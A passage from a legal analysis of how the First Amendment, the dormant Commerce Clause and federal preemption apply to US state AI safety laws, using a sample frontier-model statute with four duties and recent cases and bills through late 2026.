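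In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but the majority said that choosing and arranging other people's posts for a feed is expression, much like editing a newspaper. Developers make similar choices when they train a model to refuse some requests or to answer in a certain tone. *ai and the first amendment*, a discussion published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, raises the possibility that such design choices are protected. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *Moody* that if a platform's owners leave it to an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful, the decision may be too remote from any human choice to count as theirs.

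Lower courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not ready to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, in a lawsuit brought by a mother whose son died after using them. The judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that conclusion contrary to both law and logic.

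The opposing view is that safety duties regulate a tool. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that people use general AI systems to compose or send their own expression, or for work that involves no expression, such as designing proteins. The First Amendment gives tools for expression some protection, but less than it gives speech, and the article concludes that courts should uphold laws like SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, adds that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), weaken the companies' claims. There the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but the government's worry about China collecting users' data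 was unrelated to what the users said.

The tool argument is the better one for safety duties, but the sample developer's biological-weapons test measures what the model tells people, so a lawyer could describe a ban on releasing models that fail it as a rule about content. Such a ban might still be constitutional. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups and upheld the ban. A rule against giving strangers a working method for making a pathogen is at least as well justified.

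### What a business can be made to disclose

Duties 1 and 2 require a company to publish a document, which is plainly speech whether or not a model is. The question is how much the government can make the company put in it.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about advertising. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that he would represent women injured by a contraceptive device and that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has only a slight interest in withholding a plain fact about his own terms, and customers benefit from knowing it.

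For decades, lower courts applied *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that harder. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled against the state by five votes to four. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about services that others provided, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

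Courts disagree about what "uncontroversial" now means. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation because the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, which forms in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

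### Forced opinions about content

In 2022, California passed AB 587, which required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year. The companies had to state whether their rules defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to provide any definitions, explain how they dealt with such posts and count the posts they had acted on. The penalty could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

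X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. A challenger normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. The trial judge refused because he thought the reports were factual enough to be judged under *Zauderer*.

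The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith reasoned that a company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but its opinions about them are a different kind of speech. To file the report, a company would have to describe its practices in California's categories and reveal, for example, whether it considers posts about election fraud misinformation. The state replied that it only wanted transparency. Smith asked, "Transparency into what?" He pointed out that customers might also like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but that this interest would not make a law compelling that disclosure a commercial regulation. The court applied strict scrutiny, which California had not tried to satisfy.

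The holding is narrow. Smith did not decide whether California could make companies publish their terms of service and describe in general how they enforce them. He also distinguished Texas and Florida laws that required platforms to disclose their moderation standards but did not name any controversial topic.

A few weeks earlier, the same court had blocked another California law, which required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children. It held that the law made companies "opine on" harmful content and reduce children's exposure to it. This case is closer to AI safety because companies had to identify risks and then address them. The court blocked the requirement even though California would have kept the assessments confidential.

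### A recent ruling on climate reports

The most useful guide to safety frameworks is a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 9 November 2026. Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

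The judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared these reports to product warnings for investors and noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the less demanding *Zauderer* test was enough. The rule met intermediate scrutiny, partly because studies had found that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

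The majority reached the opposite conclusion about the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers. It held that a report on what other businesses do is too far removed from a company's own operations to be commercial speech, and this part of SB 253 probably fails strict scrutiny.

SB 261 also probably fails. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the government had prescribed. It also held that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

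The panel was divided, and it decided only who was likely to win. The district court must still consider whether the invalid part of SB 253 makes the rest invalid too, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could disagree with the panel.

### xAI's challenge to the training data law

The Ninth Circuit also has a case about an AI disclosure law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, just before the law took effect.

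Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. For instance, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data, which is not a political matter. xAI argued that California really wanted to influence what the company's models say, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this.

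The judge was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial. He still applied intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once there was more evidence, for example that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

The court heard oral argument in the appeal on 18 November. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California's lawyers answered that the company has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the government's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November,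 and the law remains in force.

A narrow decision would affect little beyond training data. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applies strict scrutiny to factual statements about a company's own product, the public reports required in California, New York and Illinois would all be open to challenge. Supporters of the law told Transformer that xAI would probably lose. *Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, gives them another reason for optimism because the majority accepted factual reports on a company's own operations.

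### Facts, promises and forecasts in a safety framework

A safety framework, together with the reports that go with it, contains several kinds of statement. The sample developer might publish these three:

- "In February we ran our biological-weapons test on this model, and it passed."
- "We will not release a model that fails the test until we have added safeguards."
- "We consider it unlikely that this model will contribute to a catastrophe."

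The first is a historical fact about the company's own product, similar to its emissions figures. A law requiring its disclosure should survive intermediate scrutiny and perhaps qualify for *Zauderer* review.

The second describes a policy. It resembles the terms of service that X Corp. had to post, a requirement the company did not challenge on appeal. Developers also publish such promises voluntarily, partly to reassure customers. This helps the government, because an economic motive is one sign of commercial speech, and the Ninth Circuit found no such motive behind the reports in *X Corp.*

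The third statement is a forecast about a disputed danger. A developer would say that SB 261 also demanded a prediction, in terms set by the government, on a subject that divides the public. If the legislature defines a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and tells the company to estimate the likelihood of one, it supplies the framework as well as the question, and the company may sincerely believe that such catastrophes are science fiction.

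One decent reply is that the forecast concerns the company's own product, whereas SB 261 required companies to report on the effects of climate change and of other people's laws. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers also have to assess what could go wrong with their products, and few people regard that as forced political speech. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court expressly left established safety warnings alone. But after *Sanchez*, a compulsory public forecast is the part of a framework most likely to be struck down in California. Federal courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

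Legislators who choose transparency rules because they burden developers less may end up with a law that is harder to defend against a free speech claim. The Ninth Circuit counted direct regulation as a less restrictive alternative, since it leaves a company's speech alone. For example, a law that made a developer run the biological-weapons test and withhold a failing model could be easier to defend than one requiring a public essay on biological risk, even though it would burden the developer far more.

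### Two laws against AI-made images

Courts have also considered laws that restrict what people make with AI. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch, records that xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company argued that the law was an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is critical of both Musk and nudification apps, agreed that Minnesota had not drawn the law narrowly enough.

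A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing. The judge also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI would win on the First Amendment. The company appealed the same day. On 2 October, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the ban. That order does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

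The challengers to a Montana law on political deepfakes won on free speech grounds. The political committee Accountability in State Government had sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and a state official opened an investigation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a federal judge ruled on 16 September 2026 that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint. The judge held that protecting elections is a compelling interest but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

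The injunction covers only the committee and its treasurer, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) restricted orders that protect people who aren't parties to the lawsuit. If one developer won a similar order against the sample statute, the others would still have to comply until they won orders of their own.

Neither case has much bearing on safety rules. Minnesota and Montana restricted particular images because of what they show, whereas a duty to test a model or report an accident applies whatever the message is. Montana's law also applied to political campaigning, where free speech protection is strongest. The Montana ruling does confirm that a message keeps its protection when someone uses AI to make it.

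### Duties 1, 2 and 4

Duty 1 is partly safe from a free speech challenge. Requiring a company to follow its published framework regulates conduct, because the company must run the tests it promised to run. Requiring it to publish is probably valid for test results and its own policies, but doubtful for public predictions of catastrophe.

Duty 2 is the safest of the three from a free speech challenge. An incident report states what happened to the company's own model within the last 72 hours, and it goes to officials who may need to act. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings confidentially to the financial regulator. A court would be more sceptical if the form required the sample developer to say what the incident means for the future of AI.

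Duty 4 is harder to judge, because no court has decided whether releasing a frontier model is speech. If the developer sells access to a model that stays on its own servers, a judge could reasonably treat the licence like approval for any other dangerous product. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has a better free speech argument, because it is distributing information, as Bernstein wanted to do. If a court accepted that argument, the licence would be a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. Under those requirements, an agency could not hold up the release of an open-weight model for a year while it reviewed the model.

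Careful drafting can reduce these risks.

- Ask for facts, and let companies describe danger in their own words. California's decision to let developers set their own danger levels helps on this point, because the company is reporting its own policy.
- Send risk forecasts to a regulator in confidence, and publish only test results and policies. This spares the company a public statement on a contested subject. The ruling on the children's risk assessments shows that secrecy is not a complete defence, so the regulator should ask about measurable abilities and steps taken.
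- Collect evidence before passing the law. A legislature may rely on speculation when it regulates conduct, but under intermediate scrutiny judges look for proof. In *Sanchez*, they accepted the studies on emissions and rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading statements, because the record did not support it.
- Limit the grounds for refusing a licence to what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. An official who could also consider whether its answers were biased or unpatriotic would have a censor's power.
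- Add a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part.

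## Checking a US state law against interstate commerce and federal law

A law on AI developers can pass every test so far and still fail because a US state enacted it. A company that changes its safety practices to obey New York law will usually change them for customers in Ohio too, even though Ohioans can't vote for New York's legislators. Under the Constitution, states may not interfere too much with trade among themselves, and valid federal law overrides state law. Neither limit applies to an act of Congress, so they matter to the sample statute only if a US state enacts it.

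### What US states may do to interstate trade

The Supreme Court has inferred from the Constitution a limit on how US states may affect interstate commerce, even when Congress has not legislated. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, bars state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or unduly burden it.

A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails in court. Michigan let its own wineries ship wine directly to consumers but barred most out-of-state wineries from doing so, and the Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005).

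The sample statute treats every large frontier developer alike, wherever it is based. If Illinois enacted it, nearly all the companies it covered would come from other US states, but the Supreme Court rejected an objection of that kind in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). Maryland had barred oil producers and refiners from running petrol stations, and the burden fell entirely on out-of-state companies because nobody produced or refined oil in Maryland. The Court upheld the law because other out-of-state companies could still compete with local dealers on equal terms.

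Even-handed state laws face a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Bruce Church grew excellent cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them 31 miles away in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would credit the state with the fruit. The Court ruled for the company, which would have had to spend about $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need.

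In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court made this test harder for challengers to use. California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce hardly any of it, so farmers in states like Iowa and North Carolina would have to rebuild their barns. The producers estimated this would raise their costs by about 9%. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that a US state may not pass a law that in practice controls business in other states.

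All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary US state laws affect behaviour elsewhere. The older cases that seemed to support the producers involved laws designed to favour local business, such as rules that tied a brewer's prices in one US state to its prices in a neighbouring state.

The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Three justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may strike down an even-handed law for burdening trade too heavily, so an AI developer can still bring a challenge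 under *Pike*.

### Whether an AI model is like pork

Suppose the sample developer has its headquarters in California, trains its model in Texas and sells access in all fifty states. Illinois then enacts Duties 1 to 4.

The developer has a better argument than the pork producers did. A farmer can build bigger pens for some of his pigs and send only that meat to California. But a developer can't afford several hundred million dollars to train a separate model for Illinois, so anything Illinois required during training would change the model that people use in Ohio. Different states could also make conflicting demands that no single model can meet.

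In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law because of that danger, even though Illinois defended it as a safety measure. The law required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving between the two states had to stop and change its mudguards. In *Ross*, Gorsuch treated cases about trucks and trains as a distinct group. A developer could argue that a model serving the whole country from one data centre is closer to those cases than to the pork sales in *Ross*.

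This argument is good against some possible AI laws but weak against Duties 1 to 3, which do not require changes to the model. One safety framework can satisfy the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met California's usual 15-day deadline. *Bibb* would matter if, for example, one US state required models to refuse certain medical questions and another required them to answer.

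The pork producers also made much the same argument about separation, saying that cuts from a single pig go to buyers in many US states, so whole supply chains would have to follow California's rule. Developers can separate their customers more easily, because they can block access by location and already keep some products out of some countries. If the developer's $2 billion in revenue came entirely from the United States and was spread across states in proportion to population, leaving Illinois would cost it about $75million a year. Choosing between that loss and complying with the state's law would be painful, but *Ross* left the pork producers with a similar choice.

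A court might still consider a developer's challenge under the balancing test. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, but she voted against them because she could not weigh that burden against a moral benefit. The benefits of an AI safety law are lives saved and damage avoided, which judges weigh in many other cases. A developer might therefore persuade Barrett to weigh the two, but it would then have to show that the cost of an annual audit clearly exceeds the value of making a catastrophe less likely.

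Duty 4 is more vulnerable. If no developer could release a model anywhere until an Illinois agency approved it, Illinois officials would control sales between a Texas company and an Ohio customer. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down a similar Illinois law, which let a state official block a takeover offer to shareholders across the country. In *Ross*, Gorsuch distinguished that law from California's because the Illinois law directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state.

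A US state should therefore require the licence only before a developer offers the model to people in the state. It should also specify what connection to the state a developer must have for the other duties to apply. California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains a large enough model and does not mention California, so a company with no business there would have a strong objection. New York's law avoids this problem by requiring a link to New York.

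### How federal law displaces US state law

Preemption comes from Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over US state law. It happens in three ways.

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids US states to regulate airlines' prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 1992 to stop US states from policing fare advertisements.
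- **Conflict preemption:** Nobody can obey both laws, or the US state's law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, so the Court did not let her use local law to insist on one of them.
- **Field preemption:** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for US states. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear reactors. But in 1983 the Court let California block new reactors on economic grounds, because there was nowhere to put their waste permanently.

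All three require a federal law to displace the state law, either a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. A president's preference is not enough. As Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

Congress has not enacted a general law on frontier models, so very little federal law could preempt the sample statute now. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 and the White House accord are voluntary, and a developer can keep its promises under them while obeying a stricter US state law.

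### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Another attempt through the annual defence bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

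After the Senate vote, Phillips-Robins and Singer warned in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that very different state laws could create the patchwork that supporters of the moratorium feared, but said that similar laws could become the basis of a common standard. For frontier models, the second has mostly happened, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's law.

Trump tried again to stop US states from regulating AI, this time without Congress, when he signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by citing his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute. Congress had just refused to stop the states, so a president who claimed to do so alone would be close to the weakest position on Justice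 Jackson's scale of presidential power.

The administration's legal theory is more modest than that, because it relies on lawsuits in which a judge would decide whether a US state's law is valid. The law firm NT Lakis quotes the order's three grounds on which the Justice Department's task force can sue: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". The federal government may sue US states on grounds like these, and it won much of its case against Arizona's immigration law in 2012.

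Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, agrees with the Brennan Center that a president cannot override US state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) collects EPIC's responses to each federal move. Butler is right, but the task force can still ask a court to strike down a state law. The administration's main problem is that its grounds for challenging frontier safety laws are weak. *Ross* weakens the commerce claim, and there are few federal AI regulations that could preempt state laws. "Otherwise unlawful" could include a free speech claim, which would be the most promising of the three against a requirement to forecast catastrophe.

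The order also makes US states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the funds in the federal broadband programme that are left for purposes other than building networks. Congress can attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from US states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But that condition was in a statute and was clearly connected to road safety. A condition about AI safety has a weaker connection to broadband, and a president generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. A federal appeals court ruled against Trump on that point in 2018, after he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

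On 20 March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to override many US state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it could not do by order. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) notes that the framework also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The administration's best argument is that AI is a national market, so one legislature should set the rules for it. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Congress could in principle address both concerns with one strict national law, but the White House did not ask for one.

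The White House proposed leaving some state laws in place, including generally applicable laws that protect children. Lawfare found that phrase ambiguous. It could mean that a state may enforce its ordinary ban on child sexual abuse material against someone who uses AI, but not a law written specifically to protect children from chatbots.

### The FTC's deception theory

Trump had also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deception preempts US state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. He gave it 90 days (Moriarty, 2026), but the FTC published a proposed policy statement more than three months late, on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

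Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Suppose an employer buys an AI system to rank job applicants and expects the most accurate ranking it can produce. To avoid liability under a state discrimination law, the developer adjusts the system to recommend fewer men but does not tell the employer. In the FTC's view, the developer may have deceived its customer even though it was trying to obey the law. A state law that requires such deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, according to the FTC's statement as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, so federal law displaces it.

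The theory is at least coherent, because no US state can authorise a company to lie to its customers in violation of a federal statute. The commission is targeting deliberate, undisclosed steering. Arnold & Porter (2026) point out that it excluded ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology and did not claim express preemption.

EPIC (2026) answered that a company does not deceive anyone by complying with a law that protects consumers, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, similarly disputed the FTC's authority and added that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough.

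The critics have the better case, partly because the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) itself accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. The developer in the example could comply with both laws by adjusting its ranking and telling the employer. The laws would conflict only if the US state required the change and forbade the company to disclose it.

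A policy statement also does not bind courts the way a statute or a properly authorised regulation does. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sued a drug company over its warning label. Federal drug regulators had announced that their approval of a label preempted such lawsuits. The Supreme Court gave that announcement no weight and upheld the damages she had won.

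The FTC statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would hardly affect the sample statute, because publishing a safety framework, reporting an accident and hiring an auditor do not alter a model's answers.

### What happened in Colorado

The administration most wanted to stop Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis had signed it in May 2024 despite his reservations. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included both deliberate bias and unlawful disparate effects on protected groups. Businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact and let people appeal adverse decisions.

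Companies complained that the duties were vague and expensive, and Polis asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect. Legislators could not agree on a replacement at a special session in August 2025, so they postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026. In his December order, Trump singled out the Colorado law as one that might force AI models to produce false results.

xAI then sued, and the Justice Department joined the case against the law. A ruling might have tested the administration's claims about AI laws in court. But on 14 May, about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on whether the 2024 law was valid.

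Nobody can be sure how much the lawsuits contributed. Colorado's legislators had been trying to rewrite the law before Trump signed his order, and businesses would have kept lobbying for changes. But the lawsuits made the old version harder to keep. A legislature that expects to win may still have to pay for years of litigation, and companies may put off complying while they wait for the result. The threat to funding adds to the pressure. If legislators see a 20% chance of losing $200 million in grants, the expected loss is $40 million, which is a lot to risk for a law that the governor wants to change.

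The rewrite also means the case provides no precedent. If Colorado had defended the 2024 law in court, other US states could have cited a win or learned from a loss which provisions to avoid. Instead, the administration can make the same untested arguments against the next law. The summary of the FTC's July proposal, which came after the rewrite, names Colorado's revised Act as an example of a law that might tempt a company to steer its model.

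MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Such pressure has limits, since Illinois legislators passed their frontier law almost unanimously while the executive order was in force. The law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "We're pretty independent."

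### The three-year freeze

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would leave them free to regulate how people deploy and use those models.

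Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would also displace California's training data law, which xAI is challenging in the Ninth Circuit. In return, the largest developers would have to undergo third-party audits twice a year, compared with once a year under Illinois law.

The main argument for a freeze is the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate based on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 AI bills in US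 states in 2025, and 131 became law. Those figures are of little use in assessing frontier safety laws, because there are three such laws, which are similar and apply to a handful of companies.

Opponents thought the draft gave US states too little in return. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly. A House Democratic commission on AI had rejected the draft within hours of its release.

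A freeze could also be challenged as unconstitutional, though the challenge would probably fail. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal ban on new state AI laws sounds like such an order. But the Court also said that the airline statute was valid despite similar wording, because it gave airlines a federal right to operate without certain local rules. Congress could give AI developers the same kind of right.

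### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier part of their draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its duties are in some ways stricter than those of any US state. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million in revenue, so it would cover a heavily funded laboratory with few sales. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Penalties for breaking the bill's transparency rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

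In exchange, section 9(b) would stop US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the savings clauses, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the bill's transparency and verification rules. The sponsors argue mainly that developers would have one standard to follow. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledged improvements on the June draft but objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

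The wording of section 9, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves several problems.

- "New" could refer to obligations that US states adopt after the bill passes, or to any that go beyond federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois, but a court would start with the text.
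- The ban on incident reporting rules covers AI models of any size, while the bill's own duties apply only to frontier developers. A company whose small biology model caused an accident might therefore owe no AI-specific report to anyone.
- The three areas do not clearly include a direct safety standard. A US state that could no longer require a company to publish its biological-weapons test might still be able to forbid the release of a model that fails it. A developer would reply that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and the outcome would be uncertain.

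On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter US state laws stay in force. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many US states require more. If Congress gave developers five days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour rule would stay in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's usual 15-day deadline.

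It is harder to tell which rule is stricter when the rules differ in kind. One US state might require two audits a year by any qualified firm, while Congress might require only one, by a firm with a federal licence. A federal floor would need a test for such cases, and Trahan has released only a summary of her proposal. A floor would also give industry much less of the uniformity it wants, since developers would still have to check every US state for stricter rules.

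None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won the House in November, and Axios had predicted in June that if they did, their own framework would probably replace the deal between Trahan and Obernolte as the basis for legislation.

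The election makes a broad freeze on state AI laws less likely, but it does not guarantee a federal minimum standard that states may exceed. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that left California's law in place. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom was therefore right to argue, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise.

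### The sample statute if a US state enacts it

The table applies only the two limits in this section, so a duty that passes here could still violate the First Amendment.

| | Present law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | FRONTIER Act with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty 1: publish and follow a framework | Valid | Probably frozen for three years | Publishing displaced; the duty to follow a framework is uncertain | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
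| Duty 2: report within 72 hours | Valid | Probably frozen for three years | Displaced | Survives if the federal deadline is longer |
| Duty 3: annual audit | Valid | Probably frozen for three years | Displaced | Survives if stricter than the federal audit |
| Duty 4: licence before release | Probably valid if limited to offering the model within the US state | Uncertain, because release could count as deployment | Probably displaced | Probably survives, since the bill requires no general licence |

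The entries in the FRONTIER Act column depend on a court reading "new" as the sponsors intended. Duty 4 probably falls under section 9 because the clause on audits also covers any requirement to get "approval" before releasing a model, if the requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

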